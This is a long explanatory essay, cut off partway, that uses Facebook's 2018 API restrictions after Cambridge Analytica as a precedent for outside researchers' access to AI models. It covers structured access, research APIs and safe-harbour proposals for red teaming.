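# Facebook's 2018 API restrictions after Cambridge Analytica as a precedent for access to AI models

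## What Facebook closed in April 2018, and why

On 4 April 2018, Facebook announced limits on the data that outside software could read from Facebook and Instagram through their APIs. Less than three weeks earlier, newspapers had reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The company tightened the limits further over the following months. Social scientists had been using the same APIs as commercial developers, so the limits applied to them too. Writers on AI governance now cite the episode when they discuss who should be able to study the most capable AI models, and whether the companies that own those models should decide.

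### Why outside software could read Facebook

An application programming interface (API) lets outside software send requests to a company's system and receive data or results. For example, a program can use Facebook's API to request the posts on a page and store them in a database. Facebook launched its Platform, a set of APIs and tools for outside developers, in 2007. Archibong (2018), the company's vice president for product partnerships, wrote in *API and Other Platform Product Changes* that the aim was to make people's experience online more personalised and connected.

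Sandy Parakilas, who oversaw app developers' compliance at Facebook in 2011 and 2012, described a more commercial bargain to British MPs (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018). Developers built for free the features that Facebook lacked, which drew more people to the site. In return, the developers got access to Facebook's audience and a lot of data about it. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *History of the Cambridge Analytica Controversy* gives the example of FarmVille, a game that used the API to show players which of their friends were playing.

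According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), Facebook generally did not vet developers before giving them access to its APIs; developers ticked a box agreeing to its policies. Researchers used the same APIs to assemble large collections of posts around elections or protests, as Bastos and Walker (2018) explain in *Facebook's data lockdown is a disaster for academic researchers*. The alternative was scraping, in which a program extracts text from web pages, but this was laborious, yielded far less data, and broke Facebook's terms of service.

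### How the data reached Cambridge Analytica

Aleksandr Kogan was a salaried psychologist at the University of Cambridge from August 2012, and people later drew opposite lessons from this about trusting academics. He told MPs on 24 April 2018 that Facebook employees had given his laboratory country-level statistics on friendships and emoticons during 2013, at first without a signed agreement (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018). He registered his own app to add data on individuals. In a letter that May, Facebook (2018) dated the app to November 2013.

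The fullest account of what followed is the 2019 *Complaint* by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, against Kogan and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive. Its allegations begin in early 2014, when SCL Elections, a sister company of Cambridge Analytica, approached Kogan about research showing that the public pages a person "likes" on Facebook predict their personality. Kogan formed a company, Global Science Research, on 29 May, and on 4 June it contracted to harvest profiles in eleven US states, score them for personality and match them to voter records. Kogan then converted the laboratory's app to commercial use.

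The app was a paid survey, though people often describe it as a viral quiz. The survey firm Qualtrics recruited Americans through panels over the summer of 2014, and those who finished the survey and authorised the app received a few dollars. Half of them at first refused to hand over their Facebook data. The FTC alleged that Kogan and the client then added a promise that the app would not download names or "any other identifiable information", while the app went on collecting each person's Facebook user ID, which leads directly to their profile. Facebook called the app "thisisyourdigitallife", but Kogan told MPs that this was a different app, with a couple of hundred users.

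About 270,000 people installed the app, but its developer got data about many more people through what Facebook called friend permissions. When users installed an app and agreed to its requests, the developer also received data about their friends, even those who had never seen the app. Friends could prevent this only by finding a setting that Facebook kept apart from its main privacy page. Parakilas told MPs that 270,000 installers with around 200 friends each would come to roughly 50 million people. The FTC put the figure at 50 to 65 million friends. Facebook estimated that the information of up to 87 million people "may have been" improperly shared.

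Kogan used the installers' survey answers and likes to train an algorithm that could predict personality from likes alone. This made friends' data useful, because the algorithm could score friends who had not answered the survey. SCL received the scores and matched voter records, first for the eleven states and then, under a second agreement in January 2015, for the other thirty-nine. In April 2015 the parties agreed that SCL would also get the Facebook data on which Kogan had trained the algorithm.

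Facebook's rules allowed Kogan to collect the data but not to pass it on, and the company suspended him and Cambridge Analytica in March 2018 over the transfer. Facebook's deputy general counsel rejected the phrase "data breach" in *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* (Grewal, 2018), arguing that nobody had hacked anything and everyone involved had consented. He was right that there was no hack, but his claim about consent is hard to reconcile with the promise the installers read, or with the fact that their friends had consented only by not changing a setting.

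### Why Facebook could not take it back

Parakilas told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that once Facebook's servers had sent data to a developer, the company could no longer see or control it. Facebook heard of violations mainly from journalists and the developer's competitors. It could then call the developer and demand an explanation, demand an audit of the developer's storage, ban the app, or sue. Parakilas could not remember a single physical audit in sixteen months, and said he mostly called developers and threatened them with the other options.

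An audit might not have helped much. A voter profile built from someone's likes no longer contains the likes, so even a digital watermark in the original data would not show where the profile came from. A developer could also keep a hidden copy of the data on a separate drive. Parakilas left Facebook before Kogan's app existed and was describing an earlier period, but the Kogan case was similar. Facebook removed the app in 2015, which stopped new requests but left existing copies in place, and demanded that everyone holding the data destroy it. They certified that they had, but in March 2018 the company received reports that some of the data survived. A year later the FTC alleged that people still held the data, or models built from it.

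### The route Kogan used was already shut

On 30 April 2014 Facebook announced that apps would no longer get data about a user's friends through that user. Spehar (2014) wrote in *The New Facebook Login and Graph API 2.0* that people had told the company they were often surprised when a friend shared their information with an app. The change applied to new apps immediately, but existing apps had a year to comply. Kogan's app dated from 2013, so it kept its access through the summer of 2014, when the survey ran. The FTC considered this access part of what made Kogan an appealing partner. On 30 April 2015 Facebook began moving all remaining apps to the new rules, as Cross (2015) had warned developers in *What to Expect on April 30*.

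The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that dozens of "whitelisted" developers kept access to friends' data under private arrangements, some until June 2018. All other developers had lost that access almost three years before Facebook announced the 2018 restrictions, which cut off other kinds of access.

The 2014 change also created app review, which requires outside apps to get Facebook's approval before requesting certain data. Until then, the company had checked very little in advance. Its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, conceded to MPs that it had not read all the terms of Kogan's app (Bangor Daily News, 2018). Facebook (2018) told German parliamentary committees that it had rejected more than half of the apps submitted between April 2014 and April 2018.

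### What changed on 4 April 2018

Facebook paused app review in March 2018 while it rewrote the rules (Archibong, 2018, *Facebook Platform Changes in Development*). Schroepfer announced the new rules in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*, which listed nine changes, five of them to the interfaces that developers used to read data. "Login" in the table is the button that lets people sign in to other companies' apps with a Facebook account.

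| Interface | What an app could read before | What it could read after | Who had to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Events a consenting user hosted or attended, private ones included, with guest lists and wall posts | Event information without guest lists or wall posts | The user and Facebook |
| Groups | Content of closed groups with a member's or administrator's permission; of secret groups with an administrator's | Posts and comments, but no member list, and no author names or pictures unless the member agreed | A group administrator and Facebook |
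| Pages | Posts and comments on any Page | Posts and comments, for approved apps only | Facebook |
| Login | A consenting user's likes, photos, posts and check-ins; also religion, politics, relationships, education and work history | Likes, photos, posts and check-ins only | The user and Facebook, under a stricter review |
| Instagram | Follower lists, relationships, likes and comments; public profiles and media | Public profiles and media until 11 December 2018; a user's own profile until early 2020 | No new approvals: Facebook was retiring this API |

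The timing differed by API. Apps that used the Events and Groups APIs lost access the same day and had to apply to get it back, according to Archibong. Apps that used the Pages API could keep their access if they applied within 90 days of review reopening. New developers could not start using any of the three until then. Facebook also removed the function that let software search for Pages, groups, events and users.

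The April announcement sped up a retirement of Instagram's API that was already planned. *Instagram Graph API Launches and Instagram API Platform Deprecation* (Gummadi, 2018), published in January before the scandal, had set out a retirement in stages, beginning on 31 July. MacRumors (2018) reported that Instagram ended access to follower lists, relationships, likes and public comments at once and left the rest on schedule, although Schroepfer's text gives the impression that the whole API closed on 4 April. But Instagram had just cut the number of requests an app could make from 5,000 per user per hour to 200, which made the remaining access much less useful for collecting data in bulk.

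Facebook reopened app review on 1 May with stricter requirements. According to *Facebook's Enhanced Developer App Review and Graph API 3.0 Now Live* (Papamiltiadis, 2018), developers who wanted certain permissions now had to prove they were a business, with documents such as a licence, a tax number or a utility bill, and sign an extra contract on data security. Existing apps had until 1 August to submit. An app still in development could read data only about people with a role in building or testing it, so developers could not use an unreviewed app to collect other people's data. In July Facebook cut off hundreds of thousands of inactive apps whose owners had not applied for review (Archibong, 2018, *An Update on Facebook App Review*).

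### A research tool under a developers' rule

Until April 2018, a political scientist who wanted to compare comments on rival parties' public Pages could collect them with free tools such as Netvizz, by Bernhard Rieder of the University of Amsterdam, or fb_scrape_public, by Deen Freelon. The researcher named a Page, and the tool retrieved its posts and comments as data through Facebook's APIs. The researcher didn't need approval from the party or Facebook.

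Facebook had no separate category for research, so a research tool counted as an app, just like a tool that helps a shop schedule its posts. In *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*, an open letter signed by dozens of internet researchers, Bruns (2018) complained that most platforms offered everyone a single API, with terms designed for commercial users. Schroepfer's requirement that Facebook approve all future access to the Pages API therefore also applied to political scientists.

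Facebook also said it would give Page information only to apps "providing useful services to our community", a test that a research tool was badly placed to pass. The scheduling app serves the shop that owns the Page, but the comment collector produces a dataset and provides no service to the party or its commenters. According to *Apps and Their Affordances for Data Investigations*, Facebook no longer allowed apps whose main purpose was to collect data. Page search returned on 2 July, but it required a permission called Page Public Content Access, which developers could get only through app review (Archibong, 2018, *A Platform Update*). More than three years later, in *Issues with the Facebook App review*, Delatte (2021) asked fellow internet researchers whether anyone had passed the review with the demonstration videos that Facebook by then required.

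Anyone with a browser could still read the comments, and the political scientist could have copied them by hand. But reading them by machine, in the quantities needed for a useful comparison between parties, now required permission.

### The reasons Facebook gave

Facebook presented all of these changes as privacy protection. Events contained information about other people's attendance, the company wanted to better protect conversations in groups, and the Pages API had, in Schroepfer's words, "let apps access more data than necessary". These reasons concern people whose data an app could reach although they had never installed it. In that respect they follow from the Kogan case, even where the data in question had played no part in it. Schroepfer also disclosed that outsiders had abused a different feature, the search for people by phone number or email address, on such a scale that most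 users' public profiles had probably been exposed to scraping.

The other reason was trust. Archibong wrote in March of mitigating "any breach of trust", and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told *Wired* that feedback from users showed they cared more about having their data locked down than about new kinds of apps. Critics suspected that the company also welcomed less scrutiny and a firmer hold on its data. Neither Schroepfer's announcement nor the notice that Archibong sent developers the same day mentions research. Archibong acknowledged that the changes might inconvenience "some businesses or services" and offered them a form to fill in.

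## What independent researchers lost, and what replaced it

### Tools and studies

A week after Schroepfer's announcement, Bastos and Walker listed five research tools as defunct because of the changes: Netvizz, fb_scrape_public, NodeXL, SocialMediaLab and Rfacebook. Netvizz was not yet defunct. According to Bruns, in *After the 'APIcalypse'* (2019), it failed the new app review without explanation from Facebook but kept working for a time. Rieder, its developer, predicted a "zombie existence" for it and stepped back from the project.

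Researchers had used the Events API to study demonstrations, and the Groups and Pages APIs to study public discussion. Bastos and Walker argued that copying by hand and scraping cannot produce representative samples of an election or a disinformation campaign. Lecturers also lost the data they used to teach students this kind of work.

Freelon, who wrote fb_scrape_public, warned at the time that researchers would be tempted to scrape anyway if Facebook refused most of their requests. Later in 2018 he called the new period the "post-API age". He argued that the restrictions had removed practically every systematic way to collect Facebook data within its terms of service, according to *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025). Some researchers have since turned to data donation, in which participants agree to share their own Facebook data.

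Older studies suffered too, because nobody can repeat them with the access now available, as *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) points out. The paper also cites a 13% drop in Twitter-based studies in 2023, the year Twitter ended free access to its API. That figure is a poor guide to the loss at Facebook, which had always been less open than Twitter. *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs* (Bastos, 2025) describes Twitter as an exception among social networks that researchers studied disproportionately because its data were easy to get. A count of publications would also miss the projects that researchers never started.

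### Privacy or scrutiny

Bruns, a media scholar at Queensland University of Technology, calls the API closures at Facebook and Twitter after the scandal the "APIcalypse" and suspects that the platforms used the scandal to escape scrutiny. He argues that the restrictions mainly stopped researchers, who have less money and more reason to obey the terms, while a rogue firm could still buy data from a reseller or scrape it without permission. This argument is only partly convincing. Kogan used an API because it was cheap and easy, and making abuse harder is worthwhile even if a determined firm can still manage it.

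Bruns has better evidence from early 2019, when the news organisation ProPublica was promoting a browser plugin that recorded the ads its users saw on Facebook. The plugin did not use an API. Facebook rewrote the code of its web pages so that the plugin could no longer recognise the ads, saying it needed "to keep people's information safe". The users had installed the plugin themselves, and advertisers had paid for the ads to be seen, so it is hard to see what privacy interest the change protected. But the episode came most of a year after the 2018 restrictions and doesn't establish why Facebook introduced them.

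Bruns allows that the platforms may have damaged research "by accident or design". He also expects disagreement inside the companies, since their engineers could use outside research on spam and abuse while their publicity departments had reason to fear it. Justin Littman of Stanford, whom Bruns quotes, offers a more mundane explanation: research had become a liability, brought the companies little direct benefit, and it was "easier to say no". The April announcement did not mention research, which is consistent with Littman's explanation.

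Bastos and Walker note that Facebook introduced several limits in February 2018, a month before the scandal broke. It had also planned to retire an older version of its API in April, which would stop apps from reading the IDs of people who posted in public forums. The scandal therefore did not start the restrictions. But the dates don't show why Facebook imposed them, because a company sincerely worried about privacy might well hide those IDs.

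Some researchers also support the privacy case. Rieder had warned in 2013 that Facebook gave apps too much data. The psychologist Joanne Hinds said in a University of Bath press release about the 2023 API changes that such changes "can be well intentioned and necessary". Her example was the response to Cambridge Analytica, because it stopped outsiders from getting personal data without consent. She also warned there that the 2023 changes were pushing researchers to abandon projects or collect data by unofficial means.

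Hinds's example is strongest for friends' data, which most apps had already lost by 2015. It also covers some of what Facebook closed in 2018, such as guest lists of private events. It is much weaker for a political party's public posts on its own Page. Facebook could have protected commenters' identities and still let researchers collect the party's posts.

### Whether AI explains the restrictions

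Burnat and Davidson propose a more general pattern, which they call the "accountability paradox". They compared X (formerly Twitter), Reddit, TikTok and Meta (Facebook's parent company) from 2018 to 2024, and concluded that platforms give outsiders less access as they rely more on AI to moderate and recommend posts.

Testing for a link between access restrictions and AI deployment would require the dates of both. Burnat and Davidson date Facebook's restrictions to 2018, X's to February 2023, Reddit's to July 2023, and Meta's closure of CrowdTangle, a research tool, to August 2024. They write that CrowdTangle closed "precisely as" Meta expanded its AI recommendations, but they don't date the expansion. Even a full set of dates would prove little about cause, because platforms added AI throughout these years and almost any restriction would fall close to some deployment. TikTok, their example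 of a highly algorithmic platform with very little access, had never given researchers much access.

AI probably contributed to the later closures, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text, which makes users' posts valuable. Mimizuka and colleagues think this made platforms more cautious about giving data away. Reddit, for instance, charges researchers about $12,000 a year and has a commercial data agreement with OpenAI. But demand for training data cannot explain Facebook's 2018 API restrictions.

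Burnat and Davidson also argue that all four platforms give commercial partners more data than researchers, and that this undermines the appeal to privacy. The comparison is loose for Facebook, because a shop that uses the API to manage its own Page mostly needs data about that Page, whereas a researcher wants data about other people's Pages.

### What Facebook offered instead

The company provided three main substitutes after 2018. CrowdTangle already existed, but it became far more important once the APIs had closed.

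| Substitute | Who chose the researchers | What they got | How they could check it | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Science One, from 2018 | Peer reviewers and an ethics panel, then two academic co-chairs | Statistics about links shared on Facebook, with random noise added | Only against other figures that Facebook published | Facebook, by not supplying data |
| CrowdTangle, until August 2024 | Facebook | Public posts from larger Pages and groups, and from some Instagram profiles | By opening the posts in a browser | Facebook, which did |
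| Meta Content Library, from 2023 | A University of Michigan data archive, under Meta's conditions | Public content from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, mostly for use on Meta's system | By opening posts one at a time; they can export very little | Meta |

Facebook announced what became Social Science One within days of the April restrictions. Gary King of Harvard and Nate Persily of Stanford founded it, seven foundations supported it, and the Social Science Research Council organised the peer review. Independent academics without data cannot find out much, and academics who work inside a company usually need its approval to publish. King and Persily wanted to avoid both problems, so under their plan Facebook would supply data and have no say over publication.

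In return, the first call for proposals ruled out research into Facebook's "internal corporate policies, decisions, or product development", along with work done for journalism or advocacy. King and Persily reasoned that few companies would help with research designed only to evaluate their own conduct. Bruns objected that the rule excluded the most important question, whether Facebook's design and policies had helped disinformation spread. He also criticised the co-chairs' power to reject proposals that had passed both reviews. They could base a rejection on confidential information from Facebook, and applicants seem to have had no way to appeal.

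The main dataset arrived in February 2020, almost two years after the announcement. By then the foundations had threatened to withdraw because of the delays. Facebook had applied differential privacy to it, a technique that adds random numbers to each count so that nobody can work out whether a particular person clicked on a link. The counts for popular links stay roughly right, but for a rarely shared link the random number can be larger than the true count.

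A worse problem emerged in September 2021. Mimizuka and colleagues report that half of the dataset was missing because of an error in production. Facebook had left out American users whose political leanings it could not detect, so a dataset meant for studying politics over-represented politically engaged users. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the discrepancy by comparing the dataset with a separate report that Facebook had published. Researchers had by then worked with the faulty data for a year and a half, and they might not have found the error without the report.

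CrowdTangle was simpler and more useful. Facebook had bought it in 2016. It let users search and download public posts in large numbers, though it mainly covered Pages and groups with more than 25,000 followers. A researcher who doubted a result could look up the post. But Facebook decided who got an account and could close the service at any time. When it did so in August 2024, the replacement, the Meta Content Library, was still in a trial phase. Approved applicants did not get full access until that November, so research access was badly limited during the last phase of the US presidential election.

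The Content Library is a "clean room", meaning that the data stay on Meta's system and researchers log in to analyse them there. *The Challenges of Working with Platform Data from Clean Room Environments* (Bruns and Vodden, 2026) describes two versions of it. In the earlier one, a researcher connected to a virtual Windows computer, connected from there to a virtual Linux computer, opened a programming notebook and wrote code to query Meta's servers. The newer one runs in a web browser and is much easier to use, but it deletes everything in the researcher's working directory on the first of each month. A researcher following a group of politicians for a year therefore has to collect the earlier data again every month, and can't recover anything the politicians have deleted in the meantime.

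The design also favours some kinds of research. People who cannot program are effectively shut out, which affects media and communication scholars more than computer scientists. Researchers usually cannot export even a small sample of posts to classify by hand and re-import. They also cannot combine Facebook data with data from another platform's clean room, except by comparing the final totals.

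A clean room addresses the loss of control that Parakilas described to MPs. Bruns and Vodden accept that the concern is valid but think the platforms have exaggerated it, because data sharing among academics has very rarely caused real harm. The Kogan case is an exception, though it did not involve sharing among colleagues.

In all of these schemes, researchers were free to publish what they found, but they needed the company's permission to access the data. Mimizuka and colleagues call this "independence by permission", a phrase they take from Michael Wagner, who observed a fourth project, in which Meta worked with outside academics on the 2020 US election. Meta has not repeated that project.

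### The Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and their colleagues at New York University tried to study political advertising on Facebook without the company's permission. For their project, the Ad Observatory, thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations of why they were seeing them. The explanations showed whom advertisers were targeting in more detail than Facebook's public library of political ads did.

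In October 2020, Facebook told the team to stop. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to CrowdTangle and the ad library's API. The company said the extension collected data about people who had not agreed to it, and that disabling the accounts was in line with the privacy programme required by its 2019 FTC settlement. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names Facebook already made public.

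Two days later Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He also objected to using privacy as a pretext for other aims. Facebook had by then conceded that the settlement did not require it to disable the accounts. Levine's letter removed the company's legal excuse, but it did not order Facebook to let the researchers back in, and American law gave them no right to the data.

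### Access as a legal duty

The European Union created such a right in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms. The article requires a service to give researchers access to data if at least 10% of the EU's population uses it each month and the European Commission has designated it. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated Reddit in August 2026, so Article 40 did not yet apply to Reddit when Burnat and Davidson scored it against the article in 2025.

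Article 40 provides two routes. The first, in paragraph 12, covers data that are already public, such as posts on an open Page. Researchers can live anywhere, but they must be independent of commercial interests and studying "systemic risks" in the EU, which include threats to elections, public health and fundamental rights. They apply to the platform, which screens the applications, so this route still has much of the old weakness of letting platforms decide who gets access.

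Mimizuka and colleagues surveyed 180 researchers about such applications and interviewed 19, finishing in February 2025. Most of those who had applied had been refused or had received no answer. The most common reason people gave for not applying to the Meta Content Library was that they found the application process itself problematic. The respondents were volunteers, so people with complaints may have been more likely to take part.

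The second route, in paragraph 4, covers data that are not public. Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where the platform has its European base vets the applicants. For Meta, TikTok and X, that country is Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, explain why they need the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it does not have the data or because releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets. It must propose an alternative when it asks, and the coordinator decides.

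This route could not open until the Commission's detailed rules, known as a delegated act, came into force on 29 October 2025. The rules set up a common portal for applications and require platforms to publish an overview of the data that researchers can request. They also allow the coordinator to require a secure environment for sensitive data. Vetted researchers may therefore still have to work in a clean room, but Meta no longer decides who gets access or what they may study.

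Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024, partly over researchers' access to public data and the lack of a tool for monitoring the coming European elections. EUbusiness reported that Meta responded by adding 27 public dashboards to CrowdTangle, one for each member state. Meta closed CrowdTangle less than three months later.

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached their duty to give access to public data. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) summarises the findings, which say that the companies' burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. A preliminary finding carries no penalty. The company can reply, offer binding commitments, or wait for a final decision and a possible fine of up to 6% of its worldwide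 annual turnover. The TikTok investigation was still open in early 2026, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

Only X has been fined. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for three breaches, including its failure to give researchers access to public data. X went to court to overturn the decision, and the US government has said it will support the challenge (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Act (MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026)).

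Meta settled another part of its case on 30 November 2026, when the Commission accepted its commitments to make it easier for users to report illegal content and appeal against the removal of their posts. *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that day that the findings on researchers' access remained unresolved, more than two and a half years after the Commission opened the case.

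## What writers on AI access take from social media

Most companies with leading AI models keep them on their own servers. Outsiders use the models through a website or an API, which the company can change or close, as Facebook did with its API. Researchers want both model access and usage data from these companies. Model access is the ability to query an AI model, train it further, or examine and alter its inner workings. Usage data are records of what people do with an AI product, chiefly their conversations with it. A researcher with model access can test whether a chatbot will give dangerous medical advice, but needs usage data to find out how many people ask it for medical advice.

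Social scientists were studying what people posted on Facebook, so the access they lost in 2018 was more like access to AI usage data than access to AI models. Most writing on AI access is about the models.

### Structured access

Much of the writing on AI access builds on *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which proposed letting people use or study an AI system without handing over the system itself. Until then, the debate had mostly been about what developers should publish. If a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it, anyone can use the model for any purpose and retrain it to remove its safety features. Under Shevlane's proposal, the developer would keep the weights and give people access only to certain abilities of the model.

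This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. A developer can build them into the model, for example by training it so that it never learns a dangerous skill, or apply them through procedures such as vetting users and monitoring their requests. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. Examples include keeping the weights secret and capping the number of queries, which makes it harder for a rival to train a copy on the model's answers.

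Shevlane's main example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case and could block customers who broke the rules.

The argument for revocability, the provider's ability to withdraw access after granting it, is that it is hard to predict what people will do with a new technology. A developer who offers a model through an API can remove a capability that turns out to be harmful, but cannot take back a model once it is published, and the recipients may pass it on. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Shevlane connects this argument to the "Collingridge dilemma", in which a technology's effects become apparent only when it is too late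 to reverse them.

Readers who know the Kogan case will recognise the problem, which structured access avoids by not sending anything out. But neither Shevlane's chapter nor the GovAI summary discusses Cambridge Analytica or the 2018 restrictions, and the chapter mentions Facebook only as an example of software that people use through a browser. Readers can reasonably infer the link, provided they also remember that Netvizz users, who had misused nothing, lost their data because Facebook could withdraw access.

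Shevlane addresses the objection that structured access centralises power in developers' hands, when they have a commercial interest in their decisions and may not have to account for them. He responds that governments could regulate those decisions, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. They could also require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access for interpretability tests, which examine how a model works internally. Another possibility is a shared hosting body, a "GitHub for structured access", named after the code-sharing website. It would hold models from many developers, and its own experts would decide who could do what with them.

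Shevlane also questions whether publishing a model spreads power at all, pointing out that making handcuffs widely available does not give everyone the power of arrest. Publication lets everyone use the model without giving anyone a say over how others use it, and the people who benefit most may be those who already have power.

That is a fair point about users, but it doesn't help researchers who want to check a developer's claims about its own model. The replies that matter to them are the legal minimum and the shared host. Shevlane offers both as possibilities, and until someone creates them, the developer decides on access.

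### What safety researchers needed in 2023

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined how much access researchers need. They divided access into five categories and looked at which ones safety researchers had used.

| Category | What the researcher can do | Who relied on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send the model prompts automatically and collect its answers, sometimes with the probability of each word | Nearly everyone |
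| Fine-tuning | Train the model further, for instance on chosen examples | Researchers trying to make models more honest or helpful |
| Inspecting | See the model's weights, and the calculations it performs on a given prompt | Interpretability researchers |
| Modifying | Change those numbers while the model runs, for instance to switch a part off | Interpretability researchers |
| "Meta" | Learn how the developer built the model, see its training data, or compare it with related models | Researchers comparing models of different sizes |

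Bucknall and Trager examined 66 papers published between 2020 and April 2023. In 32 of these, the researchers or their organisation had built the model. Another 22 used open-source models, six used only an API, and six combined several kinds of access. These proportions partly reflect the search method, which favoured people with internal access because it began with the output of five AI companies and labs and added papers that cited it.

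Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models' abilities or safety relied on an API alone, but none of the 25 interpretability papers did.

Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said that access largely determined which projects they took on. One wanted to study how models keep track of what "x" and "y" stand for in a conversation, but the best downloadable models were too bad at this to be worth examining. Others lacked basic facts about the models they were testing. In one example from the paper, an author attributed a model's odd behaviour to a training method, and learned after publication that the developer had not used it.

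Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" as a remedy. Approved researchers would get more information about each model, see the probabilities behind its answers, be able to fine-tune it, and have related models for comparison. Old versions would stay available so that others could repeat experiments. Bucknall and Trager considered a model's internals too sensitive to let anyone inspect or modify them through the API, so it would have done little for interpretability research. Only the most trusted researchers would get the more sensitive functions, and an independent body might oversee access.

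The paper's main text does not use the Facebook case. It could have, because Facebook had no separate API for research in April 2018.

Since 2023, official expectations have changed more than practice. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the Code does not explain what that means in practice, and evaluators still typically get limited access, information and time. Companies nevertheless increasingly rely on these evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release.

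*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation". It also cites a Reuters report from October on the AI industry's own call for independent reviews and the dispute over how much of them to make public. Facebook's partners at Social Science One had tried to settle that question in advance by giving the company no say over publication.

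### A safe harbour for people who test models

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues describe, under the heading "Avoiding the Fate of Social Media Platforms", how platforms have used their terms of service to control access to public posts and limit bad publicity. They fear that AI companies will do the same.

They do not name the 2018 restrictions. Their Facebook examples, both from 2021, are the company's action against the Ad Observatory and its lifetime ban on a developer whose tool helped people use Facebook less. They also cite a report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X because they feared Elon Musk would sue them. Both the examples and the remedy concern the fear of punishment.

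AI researchers have reason to worry about being punished for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, a tester has to ask it for that help. Terms of service usually forbid such requests, and the company may not be able to tell the tester from a criminal.

Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the people involved, but they do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's 23 authors, who showed that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning, and the cost quickly reached hundreds of dollars.

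This is weak evidence of how often suspensions happen, and the paper says that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. It also acknowledges that it drew on the experience of people who chose to do such research, which leaves out anyone too worried to start.

Their proposal has a legal part and a technical part. It adapts one that the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, published for social media research in 2022.

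In the legal half, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers under American laws against hacking and bypassing copy protection, and waives any terms of service that forbid their work. In return, researchers test only the systems the company has listed, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Researchers don't need the company's approval beforehand because the promise depends on their conduct. The company cannot be the sole judge of good faith, and researchers may have to justify their conduct in court. The promise cannot protect anyone from criminal prosecution, which matters for tests that might produce illegal images.

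A promise not to sue is of little use to a researcher whose account the company has closed, so the technical half of the proposal deals with suspensions. A company could let universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance. Each body would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse. A company unwilling to let others help decide who gets access could instead offer appeals, with published criteria, deadlines and reasons, and preferably an independent reviewer.

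In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of the authors argue that without such protection, well-meaning people avoid investigating the flaws that malicious people exploit. Bruns had made much the same complaint about Facebook's API restrictions.

Longpre and colleagues also take a positive example from Facebook. They cite the University of Michigan's role in giving researchers access to Meta's data as a precedent for approval by an outside body. The study they reference comes from Meta's 2020 election project, which is an odd model for a paper about independence because the phrase "independence by permission" originated with that project. They do concede that companies might pick only a few partners or leave out the more critical organisations.

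OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025), a policy brief by six of the same authors, reported that none of the seven developers they had assessed offered comprehensive protection. The brief says that "similar issues plague social media", again without naming the 2018 restrictions.

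A safe harbour of this kind would have helped the Ad Observatory team but done little for Netvizz users in 2018. Facebook had not threatened those users, and a promise not to act against them would not have kept the Pages API open.

### Who should choose the researchers

In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) argue that the main problem is that developers decide who gets access. They reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection, and interviewed researchers. Applicants to the companies' access programmes often had to describe their research plans, a reasonable requirement that also lets a company reject work it finds inconvenient.

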